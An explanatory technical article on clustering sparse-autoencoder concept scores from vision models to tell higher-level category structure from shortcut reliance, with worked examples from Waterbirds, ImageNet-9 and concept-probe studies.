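# Clustering concept representations to tell high-level structure from shortcut reliance in vision models

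## The question the test answers

A vision model is a neural network that processes an image layer by layer to make a prediction. The numbers that a layer computes are the image's activations at that layer, and researchers can use them to identify which concepts the model has detected. A concept is a visual property shared by many images, such as water, fur or a fence. Once researchers have described each image by its concepts, an algorithm can group images with similar descriptions into clusters, without using the class labels that the dataset assigns to them (such as "landbird"). Comparing the clusters with the labels afterwards helps show how the model relates the classes to each other. Mixed clusters, which contain images from several classes, are of particular interest.

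Two published clusters that mix classes look much alike. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) clustered Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, using concepts from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. One cluster contained images from several farming-related classes. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) clustered bird pictures, and one cluster grouped landbirds with waterbirds because both had water in the background.

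The farm cluster seems to show higher-level structure, because the narrower classes really do belong to the broader category of farm scenes, and the model's concepts reflect that category although no label mentions it. The bird cluster may show shortcut reliance, because water is not part of a bird. A model that classifies birds partly by the water behind them will misclassify a gull in a bamboo forest.

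Clustering alone cannot distinguish high-level structure from shortcut reliance. The algorithm groups images with similar lists of numbers, whether the shared numbers stand for farmland or for a lake. Some clusters would fit both readings. *UNBOX* (2026) presents a method for auditing a classifier without access to its activations or training data. In one example, the class "baseball player", general cues of outdoor sport outweighed anything particular to baseball and led to confusion with soccer. A cluster of baseball and soccer pictures held together by such cues would show a sensible broader category and, quite possibly, a shortcut as well. What a model encodes can also differ from what its predictions depend on. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) argues that later layers can collapse a distinction that is plain in a middle layer. A model may therefore encode water and never use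 it.

### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. This definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), which classifies the rules a model might use by the images they work on. Some rules fail even on the training images. Others work on the training images but fail on new images of the same kind, which is overfitting. Some rules work on both but fail on images that differ systematically from the training set. Geirhos and colleagues call these rules shortcuts and the features they rely on shortcut features. The intended solution works on all three kinds of images.

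Their toy case is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same placement. When placement no longer predicts the category, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). Testing on more images with the same placement could not have shown whether the network was using shape or location.

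The same thing happens with photographs. A network that recognises cows on grassland may fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

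High test accuracy does not rule out reliance on shortcuts. People usually make training and test sets by randomly splitting one pool of images, so any correlation in the pool, such as between cows and grass, appears in both sets. A model that identifies cows by the grass can therefore get the right answers on the test as it did in training. Accuracy also gives little help in comparing two models. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that classifiers with similar accuracy differed substantially in how much they relied on irrelevant features. One used coarse cues spread over the whole image, while the other used finer traits that were just as irrelevant.

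Exposing a shortcut therefore requires images in which the correlation is broken. Research on shortcuts and backgrounds often uses two datasets built for that purpose.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs labelled by species and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds.

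The background here is a spurious attribute, a property whose correlation with the class makes a shortcut possible. A group is all the images that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
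| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The validation and test sets deliberately break the correlation by showing half the birds in each class against water and half against land, give or take one image. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%). On the test images it is right exactly half the time, and in two of the four groups it is always wrong.

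Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test set only because they made the pictures themselves, and the balance complicates what "average accuracy" means. They compute the accuracy in each group and then weight the groups by their share of the skewed training set. Worst-group accuracy is simply the lowest of the four. If acc(g) is the accuracy in group g and p(g) is that group's share of the training images, then

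$$\text{average} = \sum_g p(g)\,\text{acc}(g), \qquad \text{worst-group} = \min_g \text{acc}(g).$$

Arefin and colleagues report that ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training images, reaches 97.3% accuracy on average and 62.6% in the worst group. The average can be this high because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Without reweighting, average accuracy on the test images could not exceed 95.9%, even if the worst group were the smallest and the model got every other image right. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an average for ordinary training of 98.1% with the training proportions and 88.1% with the four groups weighted equally.

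Worst-group accuracy is less stable than average accuracy. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% using standard settings and 63.7% after searching over settings, while *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* reports 70.7%, with an uncertainty of more than three points. A difference of a few points in worst-group accuracy between two methods therefore means little unless the same people ran both under the same conditions.

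Still, a gap of this size is hard to explain unless the model uses the background. A model that ignored backgrounds would learn from all 1,113 waterbirds in the training set and do about equally well on waterbirds in either setting. Having just 56 training images of waterbirds on land therefore hurts only a model that treats the background as relevant. The fair comparison is between groups of the same class, because waterbirds may be harder to recognise than landbirds for other reasons.

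Two features of Waterbirds affect how to interpret clusters. First, three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes an oddity in its worst-group results to this known error. A cluster that seems to mix the two classes may therefore include some mislabelled birds that do belong with the rest. Second, the backgrounds come from the Places collection, where "ocean" and "natural lake" are classes. A model that classifies those scenes should use the water, which is a spurious attribute in Waterbirds, so whether a concept is spurious depends on the task.

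### ImageNet-9

Unlike Waterbirds, an artificial dataset with two classes and a single correlation of known strength, ImageNet-9 starts from the correlations found in ordinary photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) took classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and merged those with a common ancestor in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to form nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The dog class alone includes 116 of the original classes. The dataset is useful for both readings of a mixed cluster because a cluster that joins several of those 116 classes might reflect what dogs have in common or the lawns and sofas on which people photograph them.

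Xiao and colleagues then separated the object in each image (the foreground) from its surroundings and recombined them. Four of their variants matter most here. The last column gives the accuracy Arefin and colleagues list for a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, under ordinary training.

| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 97.9% |
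| Mixed-same | unchanged | from another image of the same class | 90.5% |
| Mixed-rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class | 79.2% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 88.5% |

The drop from the Original score to the Mixed-rand score may reflect image editing as well as the change of background. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old surroundings, which may lower a model's score whatever the new background is. Mixed-same images have the same flaws, but their backgrounds still fit the class. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure dependence on the background by the difference between the Mixed-same and Mixed-rand scores, which they call the background gap. In the table, this gap is 11.3 points, and the drop from Original to Mixed-same is 7.4 points. The model also scores higher with no background than with a random one, which suggests that a misleading background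 does more harm than a missing one.

The size of the gap depends on how the model was trained. Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 13 to 22 points in models trained on the nine broad classes and 6 to 14 points in models trained on the whole of ImageNet. In their tests, neither finer classes nor more data explained much of the difference. They also trained models on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, and these reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. So backgrounds carry information about the class, and using it can improve a model's accuracy.

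The variants share their foregrounds, so a researcher can also compare them image by image. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each Mixed-same picture with the Mixed-rand picture that shows the same object in the same place and at the same size, so only the background differs within a pair.

ImageNet-9 has no list of groups. Waterbirds has two kinds of background and a label for the one each bird was given. The backgrounds of dogs or insects in ordinary photographs do not fall into a fixed set like this, and without labels for them nobody can compute worst-group accuracy. Most datasets have the same problem. Clustering by concepts is attractive for them because it may reveal a spurious attribute that nobody thought to label.

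### The steps of the test

The test has five steps. The first is to run each image through the model and record how strongly each concept is present. The second is to cluster the images by these concept strengths, without using the class labels. The third is to measure how closely each cluster matches the class labels and, where the dataset has them, the background labels. The fourth is to find the concepts that the images in each mixed cluster share, and to judge from knowledge of the task whether these concepts are part of what defines the classes or only reflect where the photographs were taken. This judgement is a hypothesis. The fifth step tests it by changing the suspected feature while leaving the rest of the image alone, or by removing the concept from the model's internal representation, and checking whether the prediction changes. If moving the same gull from a lake to a forest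 changes the prediction from "waterbird" to "landbird", the model relies on the background.

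## Describing each image by its concepts

The first step of the test turns each image into a list of concept scores, which give the strength of each concept in that image. The simplest list would be the outputs of a layer's neurons, the units that together produce its activations. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as water and fur, so its output may not show which of them is in the image.

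*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so it represents a feature as a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of neurons) rather than giving it its own neuron. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A direction that stands for one concept is called a concept direction, and the task is to find it.

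Researchers can use labelled examples to look for the direction of a concept they have chosen, or they can use an algorithm to find a set of directions without labels. The second approach suits searching for shortcuts nobody has thought of, and its most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. The vision model itself stays fixed. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two halves of the SAE, for an activation $x$, as

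$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per concept, and adds a separate offset for each concept. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves a list of scores $f(x)$. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each score by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. These columns are the concept directions, and Beattie and colleagues use a dictionary of 16,384 of them.

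Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the scores multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Neither term uses class labels.

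To see why the penalty matters, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the scores add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour the second, which uses a single concept.

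The penalty grows with the size of the scores as well as their number, so it pushes strong scores down too. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and limiting the number of concepts directly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) writes the encoder as $z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x)$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The ReLU version that Beattie and colleagues selected used 379 concepts per activation on average, while their best TopK version used 64.

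Dictionary size affects how easily clustering can find higher-level structure. In a large dictionary, one general concept may split into several specialised ones, which is called feature splitting. If "dog" splits into one concept for terriers and another for hounds, two dog pictures may share no concepts, and a clustering algorithm is less likely to group them. Matryoshka SAEs counter this by training nested dictionaries, each of which contains the smaller ones and must reconstruct the activation on its own. This encourages the concepts in the smallest dictionaries to be general.

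The loss has no term for concepts that people would recognise. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee such concepts, and Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a sparse dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions is at most a necessary condition for them. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the directions match real concepts.

### From patches to one list per image

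Many vision models are transformers, which cut an image into small squares called patches and compute an activation for each. Most also compute one for the whole image, called the class token. Applying the SAE to the class token directly gives one list of scores per image. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, as does *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) for most of its models. Other papers train the SAE on patch activations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) samples patches at random, subtracts the average activation and scales each result to length one, so only its direction matters.

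Scores for patches show where in the image a concept appears, but clustering images requires one list for each image. Combining the patch scores into such a list is called pooling. If $z_{j,k}$ is the score of concept $k$ in patch $j$ and the image has $s$ patches, the two common choices are

$$\text{max: } \max_{j} z_{j,k}, \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} z_{j,k}.$$

Beattie and colleagues and Chiaburu and colleagues both take the maximum. Each choice discards something, as three invented images with 256 patches show.

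| Image | Score for "water" | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull in front of a lake | 2 in 128 patches, 0 elsewhere | 2 | 1 |
| Gull beside a puddle | 2 in 2 patches, 0 elsewhere | 2 | 0.016 |
| Gull in blue haze | 1 in all 256 patches | 1 | 1 |

Max pooling loses the extent of a concept, so the lake and the puddle look identical. It also lets one misread patch determine the score for the whole image. Mean pooling combines extent with strength, so the lake and the haze look identical and the puddle almost vanishes. Because it counts extent, mean pooling also gives large backgrounds more influence on the clusters than small objects such as beaks. A researcher who finds that images cluster by background should therefore check whether they still do with max pooling. Both methods discard position, so neither list shows whether the water was behind the bird or in a corner.

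The order of averaging and applying the SAE also affects the scores. Suppose the encoder's value for water, before ReLU, is 2 in half the patches and −2 in the other half. Applying the SAE to each patch and then averaging gives 1, because ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. Averaging the activations first and then applying the SAE gives 0, because the two halves cancel. Two studies that both report "mean-pooled" concepts may therefore list quite different concepts for the same image.

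### Naming the concepts

An SAE produces numbered concepts. A researcher can name one by looking at the images where its score is highest, but this is slow with thousands of concepts. Rao and colleagues automate it with CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Their SAE rebuilds CLIP's image vectors, so its concept directions lie in the same space as the vectors for words. Each concept gets the word whose vector is closest to its direction. With $p_c$ for the direction of concept $c$, $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary and $\mathcal{T}$ for the text encoder, the name is

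$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\big(p_c, \mathcal{T}(v)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Rao and colleagues print this formula with arg min instead of arg max, which would give every concept the least similar word in the vocabulary. The arg min is a mistake, since they describe the method as choosing the text embedding with the highest cosine similarity.

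The vocabulary consists of the 20,000 most frequent English words, which limits how precise a name can be. Two of the SAE's concepts received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave the concepts different names. When Rao and colleagues instead removed the word "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities that each have a well-known bridge of the corresponding type. Someone who saw a cluster labelled "lisbon" might suspect that the model had learned to recognise a place, when the images shared a type of bridge.

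A low cosine similarity between a concept and its name is some indication that the name is bad. Rao and colleagues sampled concepts with high, intermediate and low similarity to their names and asked people whether the top images had something in common and whether the name fitted. People found the SAE's concepts more consistent than CLIP's individual neurons, but concepts with lower similarity were less consistent, and some in the lowest group matched nothing recognisable. A second check used photographs with labelled attributes and measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in their union. The discovered concepts scored 18.3 out of 100, against 22.0 for prompting CLIP directly with each attribute's name. Discovery was therefore slightly less accurate for the listed attributes, but it can also find concepts outside the list.

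This kind of naming needs a model with a text encoder. For models trained on images alone, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a method from research on language models. A captioning model first describes each part of an image. A language model then takes the captions and scores from five images that score high for a concept and generates an explanation of the concept. A language model uses that explanation to predict the scores for ten other images, five with high scores and five chosen at random. The correlation between predicted and actual scores measures how well the explanation works. This measure did not correlate with standard measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, and those did not correlate with each other. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the concepts in a cluster mean what their names suggest.

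### SAEs compared with other extractors

Older methods can also produce a dictionary of directions. K-means sorts patch activations into clusters and represents each activation by the centre of its cluster, so every activation has exactly one concept. (The next step of the test clusters whole images instead.) Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and its scores can be negative. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) requires scores of zero or more but allows negative numbers in the directions.

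Beattie and colleagues compared these methods with SAEs on activations from DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. All the extractors learned their directions from ImageNet. The researchers tested whether those directions matched the objects labelled in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled pixels by class.

The comparison used three main measures. Average precision measures how consistently the patches of a given class come first when all patches are ranked by a concept's score; the table gives its mean over classes. Purity is the share of a concept's 16 highest-scoring patches that belong to the right class. Coverage is the share of classes for which some concept reaches an average precision of at least 0.3. The last row shows the SAE from the row above applied to Perception Encoder, which, like CLIP, was trained to match images with text.

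| Extractor and model | Reconstruction error | Concepts per patch | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, DINOv3 | 0.508 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA, DINOv3 | 0.288 | 256 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF, DINOv3 | 0.298 | 256 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE, DINOv3 | 0.166 | 379 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE, DINOv3 | 0.207 | 64 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |
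| Matryoshka TopK SAE, Perception Encoder | 0.120 | 128 | 0.110 | 0.557 | 0.092 |

The ReLU SAE found a usable concept for 26% of the classes, compared with 8% for PCA and SemiNMF and 3% for k-means. K-means had the highest purity of the four basic methods, although Beattie and colleagues say in their discussion that the SAE did. K-means can have high purity and still find few usable concepts because a cluster that contains only one kind of sky is very pure but misses most of the sky in the dataset, and purity is measured on only 16 patches.

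Part of the SAE's lead over PCA may come from its larger dictionary, which is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Klotz and colleagues demonstrated this effect with untrained SAEs, whose match with human labels improved steadily as the dictionary grew. PCA had at most 1,024 directions, while the SAE and k-means each had 16,384, so dictionary size cannot explain the SAE's lead over k-means.

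The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice between the basic extractors. With the same type of SAE, coverage was 58% on DINOv3 and 9% on Perception Encoder, even though reconstruction was better on the latter. This is a problem for automatic naming, which requires a model trained on text as well as images. However, the comparison covered only two models, and neither was CLIP.

When Beattie and colleagues repeated the exercise on photographs of fish, the SAE recovered body parts that filled many patches more reliably than rare ones. A small, rare shortcut feature, such as the metal token on the X-rays described earlier, could therefore be missing from the dictionary, and no cluster would reveal it.

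Klotz and colleagues tested whether a concept responds to the thing it seems to stand for or to something that usually accompanies it. They trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 activations and matched the concepts to human annotations of 312 bird attributes and 80 types of object. Because an SAE may split one attribute among several concepts, they allowed up to three concepts per attribute and counted the attribute as present if any of them was active. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast, or a street with and without a car. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of objects. A good concept should become active when the edit adds its attribute and inactive when the edit removes it.

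This study compared SAEs only with untrained SAEs, random activations and classifiers trained on the labels, so it does not show whether SAEs beat k-means or PCA. Trained SAEs clearly beat the untrained ones and the random activations, but they matched the annotations much less well than the trained classifiers did. Larger dictionaries were not always better. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird activations, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries therefore had more concepts that correlated with an attribute without tracking changes to it. The best size probably depends on the amount of training data, and these SAEs had far less than those of Beattie and colleagues.

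Concepts also switched on or off when an edit had left their matched attribute alone, on average in 12% of cases for the object pairs and 21% for the bird pairs. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, and imperfect edits may explain some of it. In a blind recheck, they rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. But the four images with the highest scores for the concept matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball, so the concept appears to follow the setting at least as much as the object.

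### Scores that describe a different model

Concept scores describe the model whose activations the SAE decomposes. Many studies use CLIP because its concepts can be named automatically, but this can cause errors if the classifier under test is a different network. Rao and colleagues avoid the problem by building their classifier directly on the concept scores. If a researcher instead trains a separate ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, describes the images with CLIP's concepts, and finds a cluster of landbirds and waterbirds on water, the cluster shows that CLIP encodes water but not whether the ResNet-50 does.

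The researcher may suspect a shortcut that the classifier does not use, or miss one that it does use if CLIP barely represents the relevant feature. The gap between DINOv3 and Perception Encoder in the table above shows how much the recoverable concepts can differ between two models, even with the same method and images.

The direct remedy is to train the SAE on the activations of the classifier under test, but its concepts then lose their automatic names. A possible compromise is to translate directions from one model to another. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites earlier work in which a linear map could often translate directions found in models of images and text. But a successful translation shows only that the second model encodes the concept. Relevance scores, which measure how much each concept contributed to one prediction, give more direct evidence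 that the model uses it.

### Concept directions that follow the background

A second error can arise even with the right model: the direction for an object may partly stand for the places where that object usually appears. The clearest evidence comes from concept activation vectors (CAVs), which are concept directions found with labelled examples. (Rao and colleagues use a similar phrase for the list of concept scores of one image, which is a different thing.) To find a CAV for "horse", a researcher collects activations from images with and without horses and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate them. The probe learns a direction $v$ and an offset $b$ such that

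$$v \cdot z + b > 0 \text{ for images with a horse}, \qquad v \cdot z + b < 0 \text{ for images without one},$$

where $z$ is the activation. Researchers commonly treat high accuracy on new images as proof that $v$ stands for horses. Yet horses tend to stand in pastures, and a direction that stands for pasture would also separate most of the images.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe could perform using such correlations alone. They used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, with 50 positive and 50 negative training images for each. For every object, they first trained an ordinary probe, then ran it on further images without the object until it had wrongly classified 50 as positive. They then trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary negatives. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any images of horses.

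On the same test images, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false positives 74%, against 50% for guessing. The two sets of probes also had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that share a setting, had a cosine of 0.44. Some of this similarity may be legitimate, because a false positive for "car" could contain a van, whose wheels and windows look much like a car's. The second probe may therefore have learned parts of the object as well as its surroundings. Still, the result shows that accuracy of around 80% is weak evidence that a direction stands for the intended concept.

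To isolate the effect of the background, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that did not contain the object. They also measured how much of the evidence for the concept came from the object's location in the image. The probes they compared included some trained to match an outline of the object and "pooled" probes, which give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image.

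| Probe | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Positive evidence located on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary probe did little better than guessing. Cutting and pasting may account for part of the 28-point drop, since this experiment had no control like the Mixed-same images in ImageNet-9. But the probes trained on outlines lost only 4 points on the edited images, so editing is unlikely to be the main cause. Pooling and training on outlines both helped, but the best probe reached only 61%.

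Outlines do not remove the problem entirely. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) studied probes for more than 50 concepts across seven networks. Each probe decides which small regions of an image belong to the object. The researchers pasted objects onto scenes from the Places collection and measured how well the predicted region overlapped with the true one. The table shows the percentage change in overlap on four types of background, compared with random backgrounds.

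| Concept | Water | Forest | Field | Indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | +5.4 | +10.8 | +7.1 | −9.0 |
| Cow | +6.1 | +4.9 | +8.8 | −19.1 |
| Train | +6.4 | +3.7 | +14.8 | −22.8 |
| Cat | −1.1 | −1.7 | −1.9 | +8.4 |

Some of these differences probably come from clutter rather than from the probe using the background as evidence. Trains do well on fields, which are plain, and badly in furnished rooms, which are cluttered. Boats also do better on fields (+18.0) than on water (+14.0). But clutter cannot explain why cats do better indoors than on fields. The direction for "cat" seems to include some of the cat's household surroundings.

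The results for birds are relevant to Waterbirds, whose backgrounds come from the same Places collection. The average direction for "bird" picks out birds better in a forest than on water. The gap was +9.4 with this direction and +21.8 with a variant of the method that finds one direction per image and averages them. A score for "bird" may therefore carry some information about the background even when the researcher excludes the background concepts.

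Schwalbe and colleagues also distinguish two possible causes of the bias. It may come from the images used to find the direction, in which case randomly replacing their backgrounds and retraining the probe should remove it. Any bias that remains may lie in the network's own representation. Retraining changed the directions considerably and made the probes more robust, and one replacement background per image was enough for useful results.

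SAEs can make the same error, even though they don't learn from labelled examples that someone could choose badly. If two things nearly always occur together in the training images, the SAE can reconstruct the activations using one direction for both, and the sparsity penalty favours this. Training on patches only partly prevents the problem, because a transformer passes information between patches, so the activation for a patch of feathers may also contain information about the lake around it.

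A cluster can therefore be mislabelled in a way that hides a shortcut. If the direction named "gull" also responds to water, a cluster of assorted birds on lakes may have "gull" as its strongest concept and look like a sensible group of seabirds. Before clustering, the researcher can check for this by scoring the same object on two backgrounds, for example with the matched pictures from ImageNet-9. If the score for the object changes, the direction is partly a background concept.

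## Grouping the images

Before running a clustering algorithm on the concept scores, the researcher has to decide what to cluster, what counts as similar and how many groups to allow. Each decision can create or remove a mixed cluster, even though the model stays the same.

### What to cluster

The direct approach is to cluster whole images by their concept scores. Rao and colleagues found the farm cluster this way, then repeated the clustering with several versions of CLIP. Each time, the images within a cluster looked much alike, though the researchers judged this only by eye.

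*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It selects the patches that respond most strongly in each image and groups images whose top patches activate the same concept. An image can belong to several groups, and the reason for each group is obvious. The rule would miss a group that depends on a combination of concepts, such as moderate amounts of grass, fence and sky, none of them dominant.

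Researchers can also cluster parts of images. In *DCBM*, Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025) took 50 training images per class, cut them into regions with a segmentation model and turned each region into a CLIP vector. They sorted the vectors from all classes into 2,048 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a concept. This is in effect another way to extract concepts. A cluster of water regions shows that water recurs in the dataset, but the researcher has to trace the regions back to their images to learn which birds appear with water.

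*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) clustered the concepts themselves. The study used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. For each class, it cut 50 images into segments and grouped the segments by their activations into ten candidate concepts. Dropping candidates with no clear influence on the prediction left 1,211 concepts across 143 randomly chosen classes. Because concepts are extracted separately for each class, huskies and wolves can each have their own "snow" concept, and clustering brings such duplicates together.

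The snow example only motivates this step. The reported clusters include one of zebra and lionfish stripes and one of windows from several kinds of car. Several vehicle classes also shared an "urban background" concept, which had little influence on the jeep class, apparently because many jeep photographs show deserts or woods.

A cluster of concepts shows directly what the classes have in common, but not how often the shared concept occurs in each class. For example, snow might appear in nearly all the husky pictures but only a tenth of the wolf pictures. Clustering whole images keeps that information, so the later steps of the test use whole images.

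### All classes together or one class at a time

A mixed cluster can arise only if the researcher clusters images from all the classes in the same run. Clustering one class at a time finds subgroups within that class, which can also expose a shortcut.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, clustered a classifier's activations within each class. In one of their datasets, of skin lesion photographs, about half the benign images show a brightly coloured patch. The clusters separated benign images with a patch from those without. In 70% of training runs, the images without a patch split further, and at least 77% of the lesions in one of the resulting clusters had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the classifier scored 0.957 at telling benign from malignant lesions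 overall, but 0.875 when the benign lesions were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. The overall score hid the weaker performance on difficult images because the patch made many benign ones easy to classify.

Sohoni and colleagues also clustered Waterbirds one class at a time. In every training run, some cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. A cluster with both of these minimum values would hold about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 217 waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on land would be nearly four times as common in that cluster as in the whole class, but someone who looked through a sample of it would still see mostly birds on water.

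Pooling has another problem when the data are skewed: clusters based on background can look as if they are based on class. If the clusters matched the background perfectly, regardless of the bird, the land cluster in the Waterbirds training set would be 98.4% landbirds and the water cluster 85.2% waterbirds. In the validation set, both clusters would be 78% landbirds, which would show that they were unrelated to class. It is therefore better to cluster balanced images where they exist.

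### Scaling and distance

Suppose the scores for "outdoor", "cow" and "tractor" are (9, 1, 0) in one picture and (9, 0, 1) in another. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{9\cdot 9+1\cdot 0+0\cdot 1}{\sqrt{82}\,\sqrt{82}}=\frac{81}{82}\approx 0.99.$$

The two pictures count as almost identical when the lists include "outdoor". Without it, the lists become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the similarity falls to 0.

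Ordinary (Euclidean) distance, by contrast, is 1.41 with or without "outdoor", because the two scores of 9 cancel. But many researchers first scale each list to length one, which makes the squared distance equal to 2 minus twice the cosine. The distance is then 0.16 with "outdoor" and 1.41 without it. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) scaled activations this way in *Probing clustering in neural network representations* and found that it improved their clusters.

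Whether to remove "outdoor" depends on the dataset. If almost every picture shows an outdoor scene, the concept does little to help group them. But if half the pictures show interiors, the concept helps separate them from the outdoor scenes, and removing it would hide the evidence if the model uses that difference as a shortcut. It is safer to subtract each concept's average score over the dataset. This sets the score to zero for a concept that is equally strong in every image, but preserves the differences between images for a concept that only some of them share.

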